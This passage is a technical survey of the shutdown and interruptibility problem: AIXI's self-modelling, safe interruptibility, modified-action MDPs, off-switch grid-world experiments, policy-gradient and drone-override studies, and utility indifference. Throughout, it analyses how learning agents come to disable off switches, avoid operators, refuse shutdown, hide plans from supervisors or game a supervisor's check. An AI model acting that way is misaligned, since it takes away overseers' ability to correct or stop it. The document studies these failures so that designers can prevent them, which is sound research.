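To predict such a lapse, an agent has to treat its own future choices as events in the world. AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter devised, does not do this. At step $k$, it chooses the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

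Each $q$ is a program that could be generating the world, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. AIXI keeps the programs that would turn its actions $a$ into the observations $o$ and rewards $r$, and it gives a program of length $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler worlds count for more. The sums average over what the world might do up to the final step $m$, and they alternate with a maximum over actions for each later step. AIXI therefore evaluates its present action on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step.

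AIXI can model a worn motor, because some program $q$ receives the command for 10 newton-metres and responds as if it were 4. Another program can represent an operator's limit. But no program can change the maxima in AIXI's formula. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI believes nothing in the environment overwrites its policy. It can therefore plan for overrides of its actions but not for retraining, which changes how it chooses. AIXI is in this respect like a possibilist Professor Procrastinate, who agrees to every review because she never expects to lapse.

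AIXI also has trouble with a world that contains another agent like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only worlds within a certain class of programs. AIXI is too hard to compute to belong to that class, so its hypotheses would not include the true world.

When an agent is part of the world, the action it takes is a fact about the world. Demski and Garrabrant show in *Embedded Agency* that this causes trouble even in a choice between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. An agent that knows it will take the \$5 gives taking the \$10 a probability of zero. To calculate the expected value of taking the \$10, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the \$10, which is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

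An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the \$5 if it proves that the \$5 would bring more. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so if the agent takes the \$5, the statement "if I take the \$10, I get \$0" is true. A proof of that statement would make the agent take the \$5, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof that the \$10 leads to \$0, and takes the \$5.

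A trembling hand would remove the 0/0, since an agent that sometimes takes the \$10 by mistake gives that action a positive probability. But the agent's only evidence about the action would then come from its malfunctions. Suppose a robot takes the left path unless a steering fault sends it down the right one, where the same fault makes it fall nine times out of ten. The robot would conclude that the right path is dangerous, even if a working robot could walk it safely. To avoid this error, it has to record the fault separately from the path.

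Wyeth and Hutter compare several versions of AIXI that predict their own actions. Self-AIXI is uncertain about both its policy and its environment, but it assumes that the two are independent. It therefore learns nothing about its surroundings from an unexpected action of its own, such as whether an operator has intervened. Joint AIXI drops this assumption and predicts actions and observations together, so a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's own action. However, joint AIXI also treats an action it is only considering as evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, it fails to learn a world in which the reward equals the action. Whether it would ever choose those sequences is an open question. A corrected form learns any deterministic world.

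### A person's veto and a defect

Suppose an action is worth 10, but something blocks it half the time and leaves the agent with 0. The action's expected value is 5. If the agent can first remove the obstacle by giving up 1, the expected value rises to 9. The calculation is the same whether the obstacle is a jammed gripper or a supervisor who says no. Koon draws a similar parallel when he argues that an agent can lose its options to a demon or to an unseen bus. In practice, Langlois and Everitt's learning algorithms also treated the two kinds of obstacle alike, either tolerating both the off switch and the impairment or getting rid of both.

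The agent can still have a reason to welcome a veto. In the earlier example, act A is worth 10 or −10 at even odds. A supervisor who stops every attempt that is about to go wrong turns the −10 into 0. This raises A's expected value from 0 to 5, above B's 3.8, so the agent does better with the supervisor than without. But an equally accurate automatic cut-out would be worth just as much. And the benefit disappears if the supervisor stops attempts that the agent expects to go well, which are the ones where a veto matters most.

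Some game theorists distinguish an agent's own errors from other people's. In another of Blume and Meier's games, a player can make a choice herself or hand it to a second player, and both receive 1 if whoever chooses gets it right. If she errs 1% of the time and the other player 0.1%, she should hand over the choice, and Selten's original test allows this. Blume and Meier's refinement treats a player's own future errors as infinitely less likely than other people's, so she keeps the choice. An agent that reasoned this way about an overseer would have a reason to keep control.

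A veto also differs from a tremble, such as a slip caused by a worn motor, because the overseer has aims and responds to what the agent does. An agent that models this can predict vetoes better, but it may use the prediction to hide a plan that the overseer would stop. Possibilists distinguish what the agent can control from what it cannot, and both defects and vetoes start out as things it cannot control. But if the agent can disable the veto, then disabling it and carrying on becomes an option, and possibly the best one.

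So the equal treatment follows as long as the agent is indifferent to the cause. A penalty for defeating the overseer, like the loss of 100 in the knee example, would give the agent a reason to respect a veto, but that reason would not come from the chance of failure. A designer might instead leave disabling the veto off the agent's list of options. Pollock's theory permits this because it takes the list as given, but Hedden's list contains every decision the agent is able to make. Under Hedden's theory, the designer would have to build an agent that is unable to decide to disable the veto.

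## How learning algorithms respond when their actions are changed

An agent that can calculate the value of disabling a veto may find that doing so would bring more reward, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover this from experience. Whether it does depends on how its learning algorithm treats the steps on which someone changed its action. Some standard algorithms never learn to disable the veto, even when disabling it would bring more reward.

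### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot learned to stay inside because it treated being shut down on rainy trips as a fact about the outdoors. If it instead records "shut down" as its own action under a temporary policy, the reward of 0 lowers its rating of shutting down and leaves its rating of carrying a box at 1. With a suitable learning rule, the robot still learns that going outside is worth more than the 0.6 for sorting.

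Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's memory is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose one route earns a reward of 1 half the time and otherwise ends in a blocked aisle, earning 0, while a second route always earns 0.6. The second route is better because the first averages only 0.5. If the operator fetches the robot from the blocked aisle and the designer deletes those trips, only the first route's successes remain in memory. That route then appears to earn 1 every time, so the robot learns to prefer it.

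Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption with three quantities. $I(s)$ is the chance that state $s$ calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a stop button. The policy $\pi^{\text{int}}$ gives the actions that the robot then performs, such as standing still. The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that the robot obeys the call at step $t$. If the robot's own policy is $\pi$, the probability that it executes action $a$ is

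$$\dot{\pi}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{int}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

An agent is *safely interruptible* if its learning gives it no lasting tendency to prevent interruptions or to seek them. The exact definition compares the agent's own policy $\pi$ with $\pi^*$, the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \right] = 0$$

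Here $h_t$ is the agent's history up to step $t$, including every interruption so far, and $V$ is the expected discounted reward from that point on, without further interruptions. In effect, the agent has to learn as if each interruption were the last. The condition must hold for any choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{int}}$, with some sequence of $\theta_t$ that rises to 1. A weaker version only requires the difference to go to zero on average over time.

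This property concerns what the agent learns and does not guarantee that the stop button works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with steps that range from slowing the agent down to terminating it. Even if the button works very well, the agent could still learn to avoid the places where people press it.

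Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state world to show that earning the most reward can conflict with safe interruptibility. In state 1, action $a$ earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action $b$ earns 0.9 and leaves the agent in state 1. In state 2, action $a$ earns 1 and action $b$ earns 0. An interruption in state 2 forces the agent to take $b$. The discount factor is 0.5.

Without interruptions, an agent that always takes $a$ earns 1 at every step, which is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. If the operator interrupts at least half the time in state 2, the same policy is worth at most

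$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2 \times 1}{1 - 0.5} = 1.75$$

The second reward averages at most 0.5, and the last term is an upper bound that counts every later step as earning 1. An agent that always takes $b$ in state 1 never enters state 2, so nobody interrupts it, and its policy is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$.

The agent therefore gets more reward by avoiding the operator. A safely interruptible agent must keep choosing $a$, because $a$ would be best if the interruptions stopped, and it loses at least 0.05 for as long as they continue. The loss is small here, but it would grow with the value of what the interruptions prevent.

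### The modified-action MDP

An override is only one way in which an executed action can differ from the agent's choice. Langlois and Everitt cover the others by adding one element to the Markov decision process. In their *modified-action MDP*, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*:

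$$\dot{\pi}(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

Rewards and next states depend on the executed action. In an ordinary MDP, nothing changes the agent's choice, so the two policies are identical.

If the change depends only on the command and the state, $P_A$ simply combines the policy with $B$, the model of the body:

$$P_A(e \mid \pi, s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, B(e \mid s, a)$$

The general form covers more cases because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy. It can describe a supervisor who inspects the inside of the agent's neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. It can also describe a worn motor, random noise added for exploration, or errors from compressing a policy to fit a small computer. The formalism does not distinguish faults from overrides.

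An agent might respond to such changes in two ways. It can move towards states where fewer changes happen, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling a switch. It can also adjust its policy in the current state, for example by choosing a command that the supervisor's rule allows. Langlois and Everitt call the first tendency an *adversarial state incentive* and the second an *adversarial policy incentive*. These definitions also cover unobjectionable behaviour, such as a robot avoiding damage to its own motor.

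### Which action each rule uses for the next step

Q-learning and Sarsa are two of the standard algorithms of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a rating $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow. After each step, the algorithm moves the rating of the executed action towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma N - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

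The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the move, $r$ is the reward, and $N$ is the estimated value of the next state $s'$. The algorithms differ only in how they calculate $N$.

**Q-learning** uses the highest rating of any action in the next state:

$$N = \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

**Sarsa** uses the rating of the next action, and this becomes ambiguous when someone can change that action. *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action $a'$ from the agent's own policy. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action $e'$ that the agent actually executes:

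$$N_{\text{virtual}} = Q(s', a'), \quad a' \sim \pi(s') \qquad\qquad N_{\text{empirical}} = Q(s', e')$$

Suppose the table for the two-state world already holds the ratings that are correct without interruptions. In state 2, these are 2 for action $a$ and 1 for action $b$. The agent takes $a$ in state 1, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in state 2, where the operator forces it to take $b$. The rating of $a$ in state 1 then moves towards the following targets.

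| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Target after an interruption | Average target if half the visits end in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $a$, the highest-rated | 2 | 2 |
| Virtual Sarsa | $a$, the policy's choice | 2 | 2 |
| Empirical Sarsa | $b$, the executed action | 1.5 | 1.75 |

With Q-learning or virtual Sarsa, the agent still prefers $a$. With empirical Sarsa, the average target of 1.75 is below the 1.8 the agent can get by staying in state 1, so it learns to avoid the operator.

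The pattern holds in general. Q-learning rates the executed action, and what follows an executed action does not depend on who chose it. Interruptions change how often the agent tries each action in each state, but they don't change the results of trying it. The maximum then refers to the best action available in the next state, whether or not an operator will allow it. The ratings settle at the solution of

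$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

This equation does not contain $P_A$, so it is the same as the equation for the underlying MDP, in which the body carries out every command. Q-learning therefore finds the best policy for that MDP even though it trains in a different one.

Virtual Sarsa replaces Q-learning's maximum rating with the rating of the action that the policy would choose. Its ratings therefore describe how well the policy would do if nobody changed the agent's actions. As the agent explores less during training, its policy comes to choose the highest-rated action, and virtual Sarsa arrives at the same ratings as Q-learning.

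For empirical Sarsa, $P_A$ does appear in the equation, because the next action comes from the empirical policy:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{e' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\left[Q(s',e')\right]$$

The ratings thus account for every change at later steps. But $Q(s,a)$ is still the value of *executing* $a$ now, and the agent picks the command with the highest rating as if it were certain to execute it. If an operator always replaces $a$ in the present state with something worse, the rating of $a$ does not fall. Empirical Sarsa therefore has the adversarial state incentive but not the adversarial policy incentive.

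Empirical Sarsa may also never settle, because in some environments no policy is best by its own ratings. In an example by Langlois and Everitt, an agent with a discount of 0.9 can gain 2 and stop, lose 2 and stop, or gain 1 and choose again. If the agent always picks the third option, it gets the second instead. If it doesn't always pick the third option, that option is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always pick it. Once it does, the option's value drops to $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, and the first option becomes better.

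Another family of algorithms searches for the policy with the highest total reward and ignores individual steps. An evolution strategy, for example, tries slightly different policies, measures the total reward of each and moves towards those with higher totals. Anything that affects the total, including changes to the present action, also affects the choice of policy. Such an algorithm therefore has both adversarial incentives. In a third test by Langlois and Everitt, only the evolution strategy learned to satisfy a supervisor's check while still exploiting a flaw in the reward.

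### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt trained Q-learning, both versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy in two small grid worlds based on designs Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In the off-switch world, the path to the goal crosses a square where a supervisor may stop the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by first going to a button that disables the switch. In the whisky world, drinking a bottle on the way to the goal earns a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time.

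| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both worlds. Q-learning records each stop as a poor action by the agent. Because it uses the maximum over actions, it values each square as if the agent will walk on to the goal next time, so pressing the button looks like a pointless detour. The whisky looks harmless for the same reason. Q-learning records each drunken stumble as another poor action and still rates the square with the bottle as if the agent will walk straight to the goal after drinking.

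Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy account for the reward lost to stops and stumbles. They therefore learn to avoid the whisky, but they also learn to take the detour to the button.

The training runs mainly illustrate the trade-off, and the equations are better evidence for it. The table records only whether the trained agent first moved towards the button or the bottle. Langlois and Everitt also shrank the whisky world to 4 by 2 squares. Purely random steps do less harm in such a small grid, so they biased the random actions away from the goal. In the off-switch world, virtual Sarsa's tendency to disable the switch rose again at the end of training, and individual runs alternated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate, which they used because the decreasing rate in their proofs made learning extremely slow. This experiment therefore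 did not strictly meet the conditions of the proofs.

### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" do not predict the result

An *on-policy* algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy the agent is following. An *off-policy* algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. Leike and colleagues found that Q-learning ignored changes to its actions and Sarsa did not, and they suggested that this was because one is off-policy and the other on-policy. Orseau and Armstrong also relied on off-policy learning in their proofs. The idea is natural because an off-policy algorithm can learn what would be best without interruptions even while the agent is being interrupted.

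Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the agent's current policy, but ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong had already introduced it as Safe Sarsa and proved that it was safely interruptible. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they differ from virtual Sarsa and from each other, since only evolution strategies respond to a change in the present action.

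The label fails because it only makes sense when the agent has a single policy. In an ordinary MDP, virtual and empirical Sarsa are the same algorithm. They differ once someone changes the agent's actions, because "the policy that the agent is following" could then mean either the virtual or the empirical policy. A better criterion is whether $P_A$ appears in the equation that the algorithm solves in the long run. A programmer could easily implement either version of Sarsa by accident, since both pass every test in which the robot works properly and nobody intervenes.

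### What the proofs require

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover finite tables with a separate entry for each action in each state. They show where the ratings end up after unlimited training, but not how an agent behaves during training.

They also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which a reliable operator can prevent. Suppose the operator in the two-state world always intervenes in state 2, from the first step of training, and every rating starts at 0. The agent never executes $a$ in state 2, so its rating there stays at 0 instead of rising to 2. Entering state 2 then looks like a poor choice, so even Q-learning learns to stay in state 1. If the rating had started at 2, Q-learning would have kept going to state 2, so the result depends on an arbitrary starting rating.

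Orseau and Armstrong solve this problem by letting some interruptions fail. In one version of their schedule, after $n$ visits to a state, the agent explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ and ignores a call to stop with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. Both happen with probability $1/n$, and because the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots$ grows without limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often. On the hundredth visit, however, the agent would still ignore one call in ten, and on the ten-thousandth, one in a hundred. This failure rate may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a button that protects people. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the agent could become reliable faster. Langlois and Everitt assume that the agent explores enough, and point out that occasional random commands do not guarantee this, because $P_A$ may change those commands too.

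Orseau and Armstrong also extended safe interruptibility beyond simple agents, to an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI does not always explore enough to end up acting well, so they used a relative of it that explores at random for increasingly long stretches. Otherwise, this agent acts on the first hypothesis in a fixed list that fits its history. It satisfies the weaker definition of safe interruptibility in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. Orseau and Armstrong present it as a counterexample to the worry that a very intelligent agent may resist being shut down. It is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence alone leads to resistance, but its designer has already decided that it should learn to act well in a world without interruptions.

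That aim is not always the right one. If the operator shuts a robot down every night at 2 a.m., the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can't do if it acts as though the shutdown will never come. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Policy-gradient training

Modern robot controllers and language models often learn by *policy gradients*, and they use neural networks in place of tables. The algorithm adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of the policy to make actions more likely if they turned out better than expected:

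$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[ A_t \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than expected. In an *actor-critic* method, a second network, the critic, estimates the expected result. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. Their program mostly executed actions the policy gave a low probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1, which the program usually replaced, and they earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy chose the worst action 65% of the time and the best only 2%, so the program executed better actions and the strategy earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between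 the actions worth 1 and 0, and earned −0.54. It neither ignored the changes nor exploited them, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to later research.

More recent work explains part of what happens in the gradient. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, studied a language model that steps in to guide a learning agent. They derive the gradient for an agent whose supervisor sometimes takes over:

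$$\tilde{\pi}_\phi(a \mid s) = g(s)\,\pi^{\text{int}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - g(s)\bigr)\,\pi_\phi(a \mid s)$$

Here $g(s)$ is 1 if the supervisor takes over in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The supervisor's policy does not depend on $\phi$, so a step with $g(s) = 1$ contributes nothing to the gradient. Ma and colleagues conclude that only the other steps provide a direct learning signal. They see this as a weakness, because the policy may remain unreliable in the states where the supervisor has to take over.

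This is probably not a policy-gradient version of ignoring interruptions, because the steps *before* an interruption still affect the gradient, and their advantages include the rewards that follow it. In the two-state world, the forced action in state 2 has no direct effect on the policy, but it lowers the total that follows from choosing $a$ in state 1 to at most 1.75. Staying put gives 1.8, so the gradient makes staying put more likely. The agent would learn to avoid the operator, as it does with empirical Sarsa. The same reasoning should apply, at least if the drone could influence when overrides occur, to *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, in which the drone's policy does not learn from the overridden steps but its critic does.

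*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) examines a different kind of change, a safety filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. Engineers can treat the filter as part of the world or as part of the policy, the same choice Orseau and Armstrong faced with interruptions. The paper proves that the two treatments produce identical updates at every step for one group of actor-critic methods, in which the policy chooses at random and the critic rates only states.

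The choice between the two treatments makes no difference because the algorithm does not rate individual actions under either one. In both, it credits the original command with whatever followed the filtered one. The critic's estimate for each state also includes the filter's later effects, so the agent should learn to account for them however the engineer describes the filter. Relabelling an interruption as a change of policy would therefore not be enough to make such an agent ignore it. The proof does not cover PPO and SAC, two of the most widely used algorithms, and the two treatments can give different results for policies without randomness.

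Filters create another difficulty, which Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. If an operator limits the walking robot's knee to 4 newton-metres, commands of 5, 10 and 25 all produce 4 and earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the command closest to the limit. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the command and the executed action. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 1 for a command of 5 and 441 for a command of 25. This trains the robot to command torques that the filter won't change, which is useful when the filter is a fixed rule. But if a person sets the limits, the robot can also reduce the penalty by keeping that person from intervening.

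Even without a penalty, the way a program handles interventions can teach a policy to avoid them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that ending the episode at each intervention was enough to cause this, because the policy could not collect any further reward.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports the most direct test of a neural actor-critic with an off switch. To reach a goal, an agent had to cross two squares. Each triggered a shutdown 90% of the time unless the agent had first pressed a button to disable it. At one of the squares, the agent could also refuse to shut down. In two versions of the world where that square was active, a standard actor-critic accepted the shutdown in about 6% and 8% of 64 training runs. A bonus for accepting barely increased acceptance, even when it was four times the reward for reaching the goal. Without the option to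 refuse, the agent pressed the button that disabled the square in 63% and 80% of runs.

A version with a different reward accepted shutdown in about 90% of runs, which is nearly every time the signal came. At each step, this version received the total reward it could expect from refusing shutdown, whether or not it refused, plus a bonus if it accepted, so it had nothing to gain from pressing the button. A designer can therefore change the behaviour by changing the reward, without changing the update rule.

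The experiment does not settle whether policy gradients ignore changed actions. Shutdown in this world changed the state, not the agent's action, so by Langlois and Everitt's analysis even Q-learning should have learned to avoid it. The agents also began with 512 demonstrations of an agent that always refused shutdown and often visited the buttons, so they did not have to discover these strategies.

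The proofs assume that the agent visits every state. This leaves a problem for neural networks, though not for tables, because a network also has to act in states it never met in training. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. They then construct new situations in which most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown, provided that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. The assumption is strong, since training could well favour some of those functions over others. Even so, an agent's good behaviour around one off switch is weak evidence about how it will treat a kind of switch it has never seen.

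## Handling overrides separately from faults

Each algorithm that Langlois and Everitt tested either left the off switch alone or avoided the whisky, but not both, because it treated all changed actions alike. They propose treating a fault as part of how the world responds to a command, and an override as a change to the action. The designer does this by choosing which action the learning program credits or blames for a result.

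### Crediting the command or the executed action

Suppose a robot rates the action "go" at 10 and the action "stop" at 0. It commands "go", an operator's override substitutes "stop", and the return is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the program moves one rating halfway towards that return. If it credits the executed action, it updates "stop", which was already at 0, and leaves "go" at 10. If it credits the command, "go" drops to 5:

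$$Q(\text{go}) \leftarrow 10 + 0.5\,(0 - 10) = 5$$

A second override would lower the rating to 2.5. If the robot knows a detour worth 4, it will now take the detour, which means it has learned to avoid the operator.

When a motor jams, crediting the command is the better choice. The robot commands "go", its legs stay still, and the return is again 0. If the program credits the executed action, "go" stays at 10 however often it fails, and the robot keeps sending the same command. If the program credits the command, the rating falls to 5 and then to 2.5, and the robot takes the detour. The lower rating is accurate because the command now achieves less.

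The program therefore needs each gap labeled as an override or a fault. If it mistakes an override for a fault, the robot learns to avoid the operator, and if it mistakes a jam for an override, the robot never learns that its motor has failed. The size and timing of a gap often aren't enough to identify its cause, so the safest source for the label is the system that carries out the override.

Crediting the executed action also keeps an agent's bad habits visible. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent could earn a reward of 2 by doing a real task properly or 3 by exploiting a flaw in the reward. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy on a practice version of the task. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the agent received −3. The Q-learning agent ignored the supervisor, tried to exploit the flaw in both versions, and was caught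 every time. Langlois and Everitt prefer this to an agent that behaves well only in the simulation, because the supervisor learns that the reward is flawed.

The same test shows a limit of the remedy. A designer can record a change as part of the world's response only if the change depends solely on what the policy does in the present state. Here, the same command in the same real state leads to 3 or −3, depending on what the agent would do in the practice task, so no fixed transition probability can describe the result. This limit doesn't matter for a supervisor's interventions, which the designer wants to record as changed actions anyway, but it could matter for software faults. When engineers compress a neural network to fit a small computer, the errors can depend on the whole network, so treating them as a property of the world would probably not work.

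### A flag for replaced commands

In the drone study *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, the agent itself receives a signal that an override has happened. The agent is a simulated drone that must cross a 20-metre square among ten other moving aircraft. It flies at a constant speed, and its policy controls only how sharply it turns. It can track at most the three nearest aircraft, the tracking data arrive late or drop out, and the direction of the destination disappears for 40 of every 45 time steps. The drone therefore needs a memory. A policy without one reached its destination in about 10% of training flights, even with only three other aircraft.

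From time to time a supervisor takes over the steering for a second or two and then hands it back. The policy goes on updating its memory in the meantime, but from a flight path it did not choose. To help it resume, the researchers gave it two extra inputs at each step, the command it last proposed and a flag:

$$u_t = [\,a_{t-1},\ \lambda_t\,], \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a supervisor replaced } a_{t-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

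The ordinary observations already include the last executed turn, so the policy can compare what it commanded with what the drone did. During training, the program sets the advantage $A_t$ to zero whenever a supervisor is steering, so an overridden step does not directly change the probability of either the policy's proposal or the supervisor's substitute.

The researchers built three versions. One feeds the flag and the observations into a single memory, another keeps a separate memory for each, and the third uses the flag to adjust the observations before they enter the memory.

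To measure the harm from an interruption, the researchers simulated every flight twice, with the same starting conditions and random seed for the traffic. One flight in each pair ran without interruption, and in the other a supervisor took over at a set time. The main tests used 500 pairs for each combination of supervisor, starting time and duration. The researchers excluded pairs with a collision during the interruption or in the 15 steps after it, so that a supervisor's bad steering would not count against the policy.

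They also checked what the memory contained, by training simple linear models to read facts from it, such as the drone's position or the distance to the nearest aircraft. The score for each fact is

$$D = 1 - \text{RMSE}^2$$

where RMSE is the typical error after rescaling, so a perfect reading scores 1. In uninterrupted flights, the drone's position scored 0.80 to 0.86 and the distance to the nearest aircraft 0.72. Interruptions lowered the scores, most consistently for facts about the past, which new observations can't restore. The loss went along with worse flying. In the quarter of pairs with the smallest loss, the interrupted flight failed where its twin succeeded 39% of the time. In the quarter with the largest loss, it did so 54% of the time.

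That correlation could arise because a bad interruption leaves the drone in a bad place. So the researchers copied the drone's memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted flight, without changing the drone's position or observations. Collisions rose by 4.6%, which suggests that the altered memory causes some of the harm on its own. Clearing the memory at the end of an interruption made matters worse, because it also deleted information the drone still needed.

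| Result after an interruption | Standard policy with memory | Three policies with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Collision that the uninterrupted twin avoided | 15% | 4–6% |
| Failed mission that the twin completed | 23% | 7–14% |
| The same, with a person choosing when and how to intervene | about 65% | 21–25% |

The best version had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard policy and 69% fewer mission failures caused by interruptions. It flew no worse when nobody interrupted. The standard policy had trained under the same conditions, including the interruptions, so the credit rule alone can't explain the improvement. The extra inputs and the way the memory handles them probably account for most of it.

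The results were more mixed when a supervisor stepped in every time another aircraft came within 2 metres, which is closer to how a real safety system works. The version with separate memories then failed in about 47% of pairs, hardly better than the standard policy, while the other two versions failed in 24% and 29%. The trial with a person used one operator and 40 interrupted flights for each policy. All the main tests used a flat, simplified simulation.

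The simulator records which supervisor is steering, but the policy receives only a 1 or a 0. A remote pilot, a collision-avoidance system and an attacker who seizes control all produce a 1. So does a lost radio link, which the researchers simulate as a "supervisor" that keeps the drone flying straight ahead. This hardly matters for resuming a flight, since in each case the drone has to work out where it is and carry on. But a drone should learn to avoid areas with poor reception without also learning to avoid areas where pilots step in, and it can't learn that difference from a flag that is the same in both cases. The lost link appeared only in the tests, so the study does not show what a policy would have learned from training with it.

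A label that named the source would also have to be hard to forge, because people can abuse a stop signal that anyone can imitate (Steinberg and Gal, *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, 2026).

### Compensating the agent for a stop

Labels change what an agent learns from past overrides. An agent that plans ahead can still calculate that a future stop will cost it reward, even if nobody has ever stopped it. One way to remove the incentive to resist is to pay the agent exactly what the stop would cost. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2010 under the name *utility indifference*, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015. The agent's utility is

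$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + C & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

Here $U_N$ is the value of the normal task, $U_S$ is the value of shutting down properly, and $C$ is the compensation:

$$C = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}]$$

Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, so that $C$ is 10. The agent then no longer gains by disabling the button, because doing so reduces its total by 1 and leaves it with 9, while letting someone press the button leaves it with 10.

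The compensation has to be exact. If it were 9, the agent would give up as much as 1 to prevent a press, and if it were 11, the agent would give up as much as 1 to cause one. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that the difficulty is general. An agent that meets a few conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when that means giving up other things it values.

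Even the exact amount has a side effect. If one puts $C$ into the agent's expected utility, the terms for shutting down cancel, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$$

The agent therefore prefers actions that make an unpressed button evidence of a good outcome. Suppose a robot is building a battery that has a 50% chance of working and is worth 10 if it does. If people press the button for unrelated reasons, the robot's expected utility is 5. If the robot arranges for someone to press the button whenever the battery fails, an unpressed button implies a working battery, and the expected utility rises to 10. The battery is no more likely to work, but the robot now has a reason to cause its own shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the 2015 analysis, has described a more extreme case, in which an agent commits itself to being shut down if perpetual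 motion turns out to be impossible.

A designer can avoid this by calculating the compensation differently. When someone presses the button, the agent receives what it would have achieved if the press had not registered and everything else had stayed the same. An agent with a failing battery then receives only what it would have achieved with that battery, so it gains nothing by arranging a press. But the agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it sees no value in keeping the button working. If removing the button's wiring would save energy worth 0.1, the agent values removing it at 10.1 and keeping it at 10. It also wouldn't give up 0.1 to mend a loose wire. Indifference therefore doesn't produce the agent Soares and colleagues wanted, which would repair its safety measures.

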